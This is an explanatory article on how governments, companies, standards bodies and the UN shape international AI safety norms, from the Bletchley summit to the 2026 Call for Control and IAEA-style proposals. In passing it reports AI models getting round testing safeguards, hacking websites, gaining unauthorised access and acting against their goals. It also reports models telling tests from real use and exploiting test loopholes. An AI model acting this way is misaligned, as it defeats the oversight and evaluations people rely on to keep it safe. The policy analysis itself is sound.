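# How countries and companies shape international AI safety norms

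## What AI safety norms are and who takes part in making them

International AI safety norms are shared expectations about how companies and states should keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most work on these norms concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. Governments and researchers worry that such models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, or break into computer networks. They also worry about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

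AI safety rules come from several groups. Companies write their own policies, parliaments pass laws, engineers draft standards, and governments have signed joint declarations at a series of summits since 2023. People who want common rules disagree about which of these efforts should lead. The answer depends partly on what happens to a developer that ignores each kind of rule.

### From norm to treaty

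In the strict sense, a norm is a shared expectation about how developers or states should behave, whether or not a law enforces it. For example, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in November 2023 that those who develop frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Nobody can enforce this statement, but a company that disregards it risks criticism and perhaps the loss of some customers and staff.

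A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The leading example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which 16 companies signed in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, that trigger added safeguards or a halt. The company writes the framework, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, quoted Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body,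 who called it "problematic" that companies should decide what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. Bennett wanted regulation to give the promises "some teeth".

Technical standards come from engineers and auditors. A technical standard is a written specification, usually from a standards body, of how to test, manage or document something. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage their AI systems. Neither standards organisation can punish anyone for ignoring it, but an auditor can withhold a certificate, a customer can write the standard into a contract, and a legislature can give it legal force by referring to it in a statute.

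National law allows a public authority to compel developers to act. The most extensive example is the European Union's AI Act, which applies in every member state and allows the European Commission and national regulators to demand information from developers and fine them. Legal duties can also be postponed. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that the EU deferred the act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. A law applies only within its own territory or market, so a developer that sells in several jurisdictions may have to test and document the same model several times. Jurisdictions can avoid this by agreeing on mutual recognition, in which one accepts tests or documents made under another's rules.

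A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not specifically address frontier models. Its parties report on what they have done and review one another's performance at a conference. No international inspector can fine a developer under the convention, so each state has to act through its own law.

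A treaty with vague duties may constrain a company less than a regulator with a modest statute and the power to fine. Norms also do not become more binding automatically, though several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected those commitments to do so. In statements the UK government published with the announcement, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the American developer xAI, said the promises would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who leads an international scientific report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

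Whatever the instrument, someone has to verify that the developer is keeping its commitment, which means checking without relying on the developer's word. Without verification, a regulator knows little more about compliance than the public does.

### The people and bodies involved

Developers hold most of the evidence. They train the models, run most of the tests and decide on release. Some publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. That choice matters for rule-making because a developer cannot recall the copies once it has released the weights, whereas it can later add safeguards or withdraw access if it keeps the model on its own servers.

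Governments legislate, buy AI systems and negotiate with one another. A growing number also test advanced models through AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical bodies that study the models' risks. Some of these institutes now use other names. Britain launched the first at the Bletchley summit. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

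Standards bodies include the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which jointly published ISO/IEC 42001, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Writing standards overlaps with diplomacy. At the ITU's summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool the world's methods for evaluating large models, and a new ITU commission of about 44 members brought heads of state together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

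The United Nations General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel that supplies it with evidence. The dialogue's first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states. The dialogue is a forum and can't issue binding rules.

Researchers and non-profits that study severe risks from AI and press for action on them also take part. People in the field call this loose group the AI safety community. METR, an American non-profit, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in Britain, studies policy, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, works on safety with Chinese developers and institutions. The heads of all three endorsed the Seoul commitments. Members move easily between roles. Bengio, for instance, also co-chairs the UN panel.

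These groups want different things from an international process. Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only kind of contributor to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups ranked safety first. Stating a preference in a submission takes little effort, and the contributors were not a random sample, but the result fits the direction the summits had already taken.

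### Where frontier models come from

Companies from the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose AI models, according to UN News's (2026) summary of the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026. The report put the United States' share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

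Notable AI models are more evenly distributed among countries than computing power is. American institutions produced 59 of them in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the panel's figures as reported in a commentary by the intellectual-property firm Marks & Clerk. China thus had about a third of the notable models but a far smaller share of the large machines. However, "notable" is a broader class than "frontier", and computing power is a better indicator of who can afford to train the largest models next.

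The computing estimate also has limits. It covers only clusters that researchers know about, and it records where machines are, which may not be where the company renting them has its headquarters. The panel regards the report as a first pass, and the United Nations (2026) announced it as groundwork for a comprehensive report in 2027. These limits would change the basic picture only if the errors were enormous.

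A rule that American and Chinese developers both followed would cover nearly all frontier AI development, since each country accounts for a large part of it. Most governments that sign summit declarations have no frontier developer to regulate at home. Some of them are middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with diplomatic, market or technical weight. Middle powers can influence norms by setting conditions for selling in their markets, contributing testing expertise, or hosting summits.

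### The summits, from Bletchley to Geneva

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and develop policies to deal with them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration contains no deadlines and no duties specific enough to breach. Its main achievement at the time was that both the United States and China endorsed it.

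On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China went further. Ten countries, the EU and some leading developers backed closer work between governments and companies on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

Six months later, on 21 and 22 May 2024, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit. The title no longer included the word "safety", and the leaders now described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Still, the summit produced more on safety than any other in the series. Besides the company promises, it produced three government texts, which all appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of the EU and the same ten countries that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in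 safety science. A wider group of ministers, from 27 countries and the EU, signed a statement that named two AI capabilities they thought could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The ministers planned to work out before the next summit at what level such risks would become severe.

China sent officials to Seoul but did not sign the ministerial statement, as Jackson pointed out. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says only that China attended in person and engaged in the safety discussions. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the Seoul list, so China's absence may mean less than it seems to. One Chinese company, Zhipu, did sign the Seoul commitments for AI developers, alongside nine American companies and six from Canada,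 France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the total eventually reached 20.

The break came in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, when France, with India as co-host, held a meeting it called the AI Action Summit. The closing statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and covered only civil uses. Its priorities included wider access to AI, smaller digital divides, and AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet". Safety appeared as one adjective in a list. Sixty countries signed, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. China was among them, as Hallam (2025) also reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*,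 but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

Their reasons differed. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that policies for growth should come before safety. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government could object to. The government denied following Washington's lead, but the suspicion that it wanted to stay close to the Trump administration is hard to prove or dismiss.

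The Paris summit also disappointed people who wanted more on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in the AI safety community, had urged countries not to sign the declaration because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Both reactions appear in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that a government cared less about safety than those that signed. The vice-president's speech is better evidence that the American government did.

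India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the global South. The headline of *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) paired the declaration with "a $200 billion boost". The pairing fits the declaration, which covers access to computing resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency, and has one short passage on "secure and trusted" AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. The version published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund beneath the text, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

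The United States signed the summit declarations at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, and China signed those at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Of the two that both governments endorsed, the Bletchley declaration describes catastrophic risk but obliges signatories to do little about it. The New Delhi declaration, which had three times as many signatories, leaves the subject out. Broad agreement may have been possible only by giving up substance, although the change of hosts, and of the government in Washington, would also explain much of the shift away from catastrophic risk.

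Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities for the summit: AI as a driver of prosperity, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The invitations go mainly to the ministers responsible for AI, not to heads of government. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, wants to promote the country as a place for research and innovation and to keep regulation minimal. In October 2026, members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups asked instead for global AI risks at the centre of the agenda, more money, and results that others can check, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. The Green politician Gerhard Andrey, who was one of them and so is not a neutral source, wrote the following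 month in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* column that the government now recommended accepting their motion. Swissinfo reported from New Delhi that the United Arab Emirates is to host the next summit, in 2028.

By then, the UN and the government of Barbados had put AI safety back on the diplomatic agenda by calling a special summit on it in Bridgetown for late November 2026, outside the main series. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that the summit was a response to a series of incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. Gill counted 135 countries that mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, against about 50 a year earlier. The organisers did not plan to negotiate formal rules at the summit.

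### Four views and five questions of fact

There are four competing views on how to create common rules. Some want a world body that sets safety standards and checks that developers everywhere meet them. Others would start with scientists, safety institutes and the governments that are already willing, and build wider agreement from their work. The United States government holds that each nation should control its own AI policy and that voluntary agreements should cover whatever national policies do not. China's government proposes a new organisation, open to developing countries, that would both make rules and share the technology more widely.

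The holders of these views differ in their values and interests, but they also make different assumptions about five matters of fact:

- whether companies keep the safety promises they make to governments, including when a promise becomes expensive;
- what developers outside the United States and Europe have promised, and what they do in practice;
- whether national laws are moving towards the same requirements or merely using the same words;
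- whether institutes, companies and regulators can share test results and incident reports across borders in a form that others can check;
- whether the rivalry between the United States and China leaves room for rules that both would follow.

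## The case for a world body that sets and checks safety standards

Even if a government regulates every AI developer on its territory, a model trained elsewhere can still harm its citizens. People who want a world body start from this problem. A system that helps someone break into a hospital's network works just as well from another continent, and one that has escaped its developer's control may not stay in the country where it was built. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites both deliberate misuse and loss of control as reasons why governments may be unable to protect their own people unless they cooperate.

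Strict national laws would have limited effect because no country has a monopoly on AI development, as *International Governance*, a text from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, points out. Competition is also a problem. Testing takes time and money, so a developer that does it properly can lose ground to one that doesn't, and governments may hesitate to burden their own companies. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in September 2026 against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. If all rivals commit to the same safety standards and an outsider checks that they comply, each loses less ground by complying.

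That reasoning would support a treaty among the handful of countries with frontier developers. The case for including other countries rests on fairness. Most countries have no frontier developer, but their citizens would also suffer from a catastrophe, so universalists think they should have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Countries that helped write the rules may also be more willing to apply them.

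Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, argued for intervention by comparing AI with the arms industry. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview on 16 September, a week after Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

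### The Call for Control

Five days later, Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a joint statement at UN headquarters in New York. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is short. Its signatories observe that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They then make three demands:

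- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
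- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The wording commits the signatories to very little. A government can "explore creating" an institution for years, and a body that "enables" verification might only accredit outside inspectors. The leaders want testing to be mandatory but don't specify who would compel a company to do it. The Hindustan Times also noted that the Call is not binding, sets up no agency and defines no thresholds. Støre seems to want something stronger than the text. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), he compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspectors.

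An earlier appeal by AI experts asked for considerably more, calling for international "red lines" that no developer may cross. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reported that the signatories wanted a list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee the agreement. They left the details, which Gizmodo considered the hard part, to governments.

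Press counts of the Call's signatories differ. The official Finnish copy of 21 September lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are Nordic, Baltic or other European states, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government published the statement a day later, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined in between, as the statement was still open for endorsement, or one of the counts may be off by one.

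The United States and China did not sign the Call, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. It therefore comes mostly from governments that would be asking American and Chinese companies to submit to inspection. But not signing is weak evidence of opposition. Stanciuc noted that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

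Some critics thought the Call did not go far enough. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the American government to enforce European legislation and existing laws against computer intrusion now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported his remarks.

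Spielkamp is probably right about the timing. But his remedy depends on Brussels and Washington being willing to use their powers, and it would do little about a developer outside their reach. The Call doesn't prevent governments from enforcing their laws while they negotiate, so the two approaches conflict only if governments use diplomacy as an excuse for delay.

### What the United Nations has now

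Nobody at the UN can inspect a frontier developer today. The UN's work on AI so far consists mainly of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

The General Assembly approved the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's authority and expertise, and said her government would not hand control over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. These details come from an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote shows that a large majority of states wanted a common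 source of evidence, but not that they would accept inspectors.

In the panel's preliminary report, which Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, presented in July, the members wrote that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. They found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because, according to Tanner and colleagues, they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's work. This restraint makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but it leaves someone else to set standards.

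Tanner and colleagues listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as topics for the panel's interim briefs. The panel has since turned to the subject of the Call, and its first brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, came out the day the Call was launched. Guterres welcomed the brief and the Call together, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported, and endorsed the idea of exploring a new institution.

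The panel's independence is disputed. Guterres has called it the first fully independent global scientific body of its kind. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in *Tech Policy Press* in July that the preliminary report does not establish this. The American government complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way", and Ukraine abstained because of a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. In the UN's defence, Guterres said that the members came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. But the reviewers were the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's own office for digital technologies, so the process protects the panel more from pressure by a single government than from the UN's own preferences.

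The panel may also come to rely on companies. Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier AI developers to engage with it. Their knowledge would be useful, but their involvement gives them a way to influence the findings. These concerns matter little while the panel only summarises research, but they would matter a great deal if a panel's finding could trigger an emergency meeting of states or halt a company's training run.

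The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has an even narrower mandate. The General Assembly created it following a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles that UN members adopted in 2024. The July session in Geneva covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Compact, and the current mandate does not provide for a third. The panel, which was meant to inform the Dialogue, has a three-year term and could outlast it.

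At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, several participants called the Geneva session a partial success, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the session abstract and the way forward unclear, partly because the UN's leadership is about to change. The United States sent a White House adviser to the session, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

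The Security Council, the only UN body that can impose binding measures on states, met on AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the launch of the Call. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews, briefly summarises the speeches. The American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility" to international organisations. China called for limits and close cooperation on safety, and its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, said that the opposing position served an attempt by some major powers to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. Since the United States and China can each veto a resolution, the Council cannot create or enforce an inspection regime that either rejects.

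In November, a vote in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters, divided even the supporters of a UN role. Russia introduced a draft resolution, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, that affirmed the UN's part in discussions of non-military AI and supported the panel and the dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian outlets gave 42. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

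Norway voted against the draft two months after leading the Call for Control. Canada, which had also signed the Call, spoke for Australia and New Zealand as well and said their objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, on behalf of the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative, said instead that Western states disliked the passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and countries from monopolising AI.

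Both explanations may be partly true. Governments that favour a UN role in principle can still vote against a particular text because of who wrote it or what else it contains. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. An institution open to all states would also need money for this purpose.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

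The most developed proposals borrow from nuclear diplomacy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

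Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adapted both halves of this arrangement to AI. His plan is based on compute, the processing power that developers use to train a model, and begins with national regulation. A company would notify its government before a training run above a set size and later submit a risk assessment, perhaps a "safety case" like those required of nuclear plant operators. It would also protect the model against theft, let independent evaluators test it, and report on its data centres. A regulator might eventually refuse permission to train or release a model.

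An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national systems and monitor whether they met its safeguards. In the early stages, national regulators and auditors would inspect companies while the agency checked the regulators. International audits and inspections of data centres would come last, as a trial. Like the IAEA, the agency would have a second role, promoting research and sharing access to the benefits of AI.

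States would join to get chips. Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips, which they would need to train frontier models or run them on a large scale. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who held it. A government that refused inspection could still pursue AI, but with older hardware.

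CIGI proposes a framework convention, the form states chose for climate change in 1992. Such a treaty establishes common aims and institutions first and leaves most specific duties to later protocols. That makes it easier to sign, but the protocols can take a long time, as they did in the climate talks.

### Testing the nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce, and any theft reduces the stock. A trained model is harder to track because it is a file, which can be copied while the original stays in place. Belfield proposes counting the chips instead. He notes that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. On that measure, advanced chips should be easier to track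 than nuclear equipment.

Counting chips is a better check on how a model is made than on what happens to it afterwards. Inspectors cannot recover the copies of an open-weight model, and they might not be able to recover a stolen closed model either. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. An inspection regime would therefore have to cover the security of model weights and decide whether developers may publish the most dangerous ones. Belfield's plan includes security requirements, and its controls on release could cover publication.

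AI also seems harder to inspect than nuclear technology, because only a few kinds of facility can produce material for a bomb, while data centres are everywhere and AI models have hundreds of millions of users. Belfield answers that very few sites can train a frontier model. He expected international oversight to focus on five to ten companies, and he thought that by 2030 the largest training run might need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. A site that large is hard to hide. This is a good answer for training, but a finished model can run on a small fraction of the hardware that produced it, so the agency could watch the largest providers but not every group that misuses a copy.

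Inspectors would also need to know what a data centre was doing. The same chips can train a dangerous model or serve an ordinary chatbot, and a company has legitimate reasons to keep its work secret. Belfield mentions a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, so that an auditor learns whether a chip is in use without seeing the computation. Much of the plan depends on whether such methods would work against a determined cheat.

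Defining a violation is harder still. The IAEA uses about eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and that figure stays the same from year to year because it depends on physics. Belfield's nearest equivalent is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. He accepts that this is a proxy and that the number would have to rise over time, but he prefers it to a test of capabilities because people often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it.

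The leaders who signed the Call chose capability thresholds instead. These are closer to the danger, but an institution that relied on them would usually convene states only after the model existed. It would also need tests whose results rival governments accepted. A compute threshold gives earlier warning but is less accurate, and may become even less so. Belfield concedes that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, or if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites. A workable agency would probably use compute to decide which projects to examine and capability tests to decide what to do about them.

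Speed also counts against the nuclear comparison. Belfield writes that the nuclear regime took decades to establish and that his institutions may take "years or decades". If the UN panel's estimate is right, AI agents' capacity for software tasks would double at least ten times in six years. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, concludes that only networked and distributed cooperation can keep up with AI, and would rather expand the existing bodies than consolidate them. Belfield replies that his plan is incremental, so each step would be useful before the next one was ready. That is a fair defence of the early steps, but it doesn't help if dangerous models are built before inspections begin.

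The hardest part to reproduce for AI is the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept those inspections. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China in the same way would leave out nearly all the developers it was meant to cover. Those two countries also have the least to gain from an offer of chips, because American companies design the leading ones and China is building its own industry, partly in response to American export controls.

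Belfield also assumed that mandatory rules were taking hold in the United States, where a 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In his June 2026 order, he asks for voluntary access to models before release and rules out compulsory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note. China supports a UN role and is founding its own AI organisation, but neither means it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

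Belfield's plan would build the agency from the allied governments' network of AI safety institutes, and the chip agreement from existing export controls. Other countries would join later, when staying outside had become a greater disadvantage. A universal institution might well have to start this way, but the early members would have written most of the rules before the rest joined.

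## The case for starting with scientists, safety institutes and willing governments

Supporters of an incremental approach accept that a small group will write most of the early rules, because they expect a treaty open to everyone to take too long given how fast AI is developing. Scientists would first establish what the models can do, and safety institutes would work out how to measure it. Governments that are already willing would then act on the results. Others could join once the arrangement had proved useful, or once staying outside put them at a disadvantage.

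It is practical to begin with facts because governments that disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are unlikely to agree on what its developer must do about it. A government can also accept a finding or a test method without giving up any power, so rivals may cooperate on science even when they can't cooperate on law.

Supporters differ on how far the later stages should go. French president Emmanuel Macron said in November 2026 that France would promote European regulation and push the Americans, the Canadians and others to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi called for more exchange between countries on assessing risks, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews (2026) reported.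 Her approach could therefore stop at shared evidence, without the common rules Macron wants.

### What scientists have agreed

The governments at the Bletchley summit started the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them. Bengio leads the report, and the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and a team of over 30 wrote the text with full discretion over its content. A panel nominated by governments and international organisations gave only technical feedback on a draft.

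Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, skips that step, so its writers can work faster and more freely. But no government has endorsed its conclusions, so any government can ignore them.

The published list of the panel's nominators covers 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is on the list and the United States is not, although many of the writers work at American universities and research groups. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but no Chinese company, so Chinese developers had no comparable chance to correct or dispute the review.

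In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks. Most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements. A company can publish a framework without following it, so the count does not measure compliance.

The findings on testing are more troubling for the incremental plan. The report found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. If several countries adopt the same flawed test, they will agree on a wrong result. The report also found little systematic data on how common or severe some harms are, even well-documented ones such as AI-assisted fraud. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote in a foreword that the world's frameworks for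 managing risk were "still immature" and had few quantitative benchmarks.

Like the UN panel, Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may act too late if they wait for conclusive data. They add that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and call this choice an "evidence dilemma". The Report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't try to resolve the dilemma or specify which level of capability should stop a release and who should decide. The second edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered, to focus on risks at the frontier and complement the UN panel's broader work.

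Speed is another limit. When the International AI Safety Report (2026) came out, Bengio said the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place remained "a critical challenge". At the pace the UN panel estimated, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle would double about two or three times between annual editions.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, sets out what scientists should study next. It came out of a conference Singapore hosted the previous month, where researchers from leading American developers met academics from the United States and China. They sorted technical safety research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. They also looked for research that competitors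 could share because all of them would benefit, such as ways to verify what a system can do.

A research agenda is easy to sign because it creates no duties for anyone. The participants did not decide how much companies should spend on the work, or what a developer should do if its next model was ready before the research was finished. But the document shows that researchers on both sides of the US-China rivalry can describe the technical problem in the same terms.

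The International Dialogues on AI Safety go further into policy with a smaller group. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, convenes these meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, which began in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Yao and the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton agreed on five red lines. They said that no AI system should:

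- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take action to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help people to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

In Venice six months later, the scientists asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their models are safe, and fund independent research on verification. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 again discussed how to keep advanced systems under human control.

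The participants signed as individuals, so their statements do not bind any laboratory or government. They did not agree on how to test whether a system had crossed a line, or on who would stop its developer if it had. AI may now be close to crossing one of the lines. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

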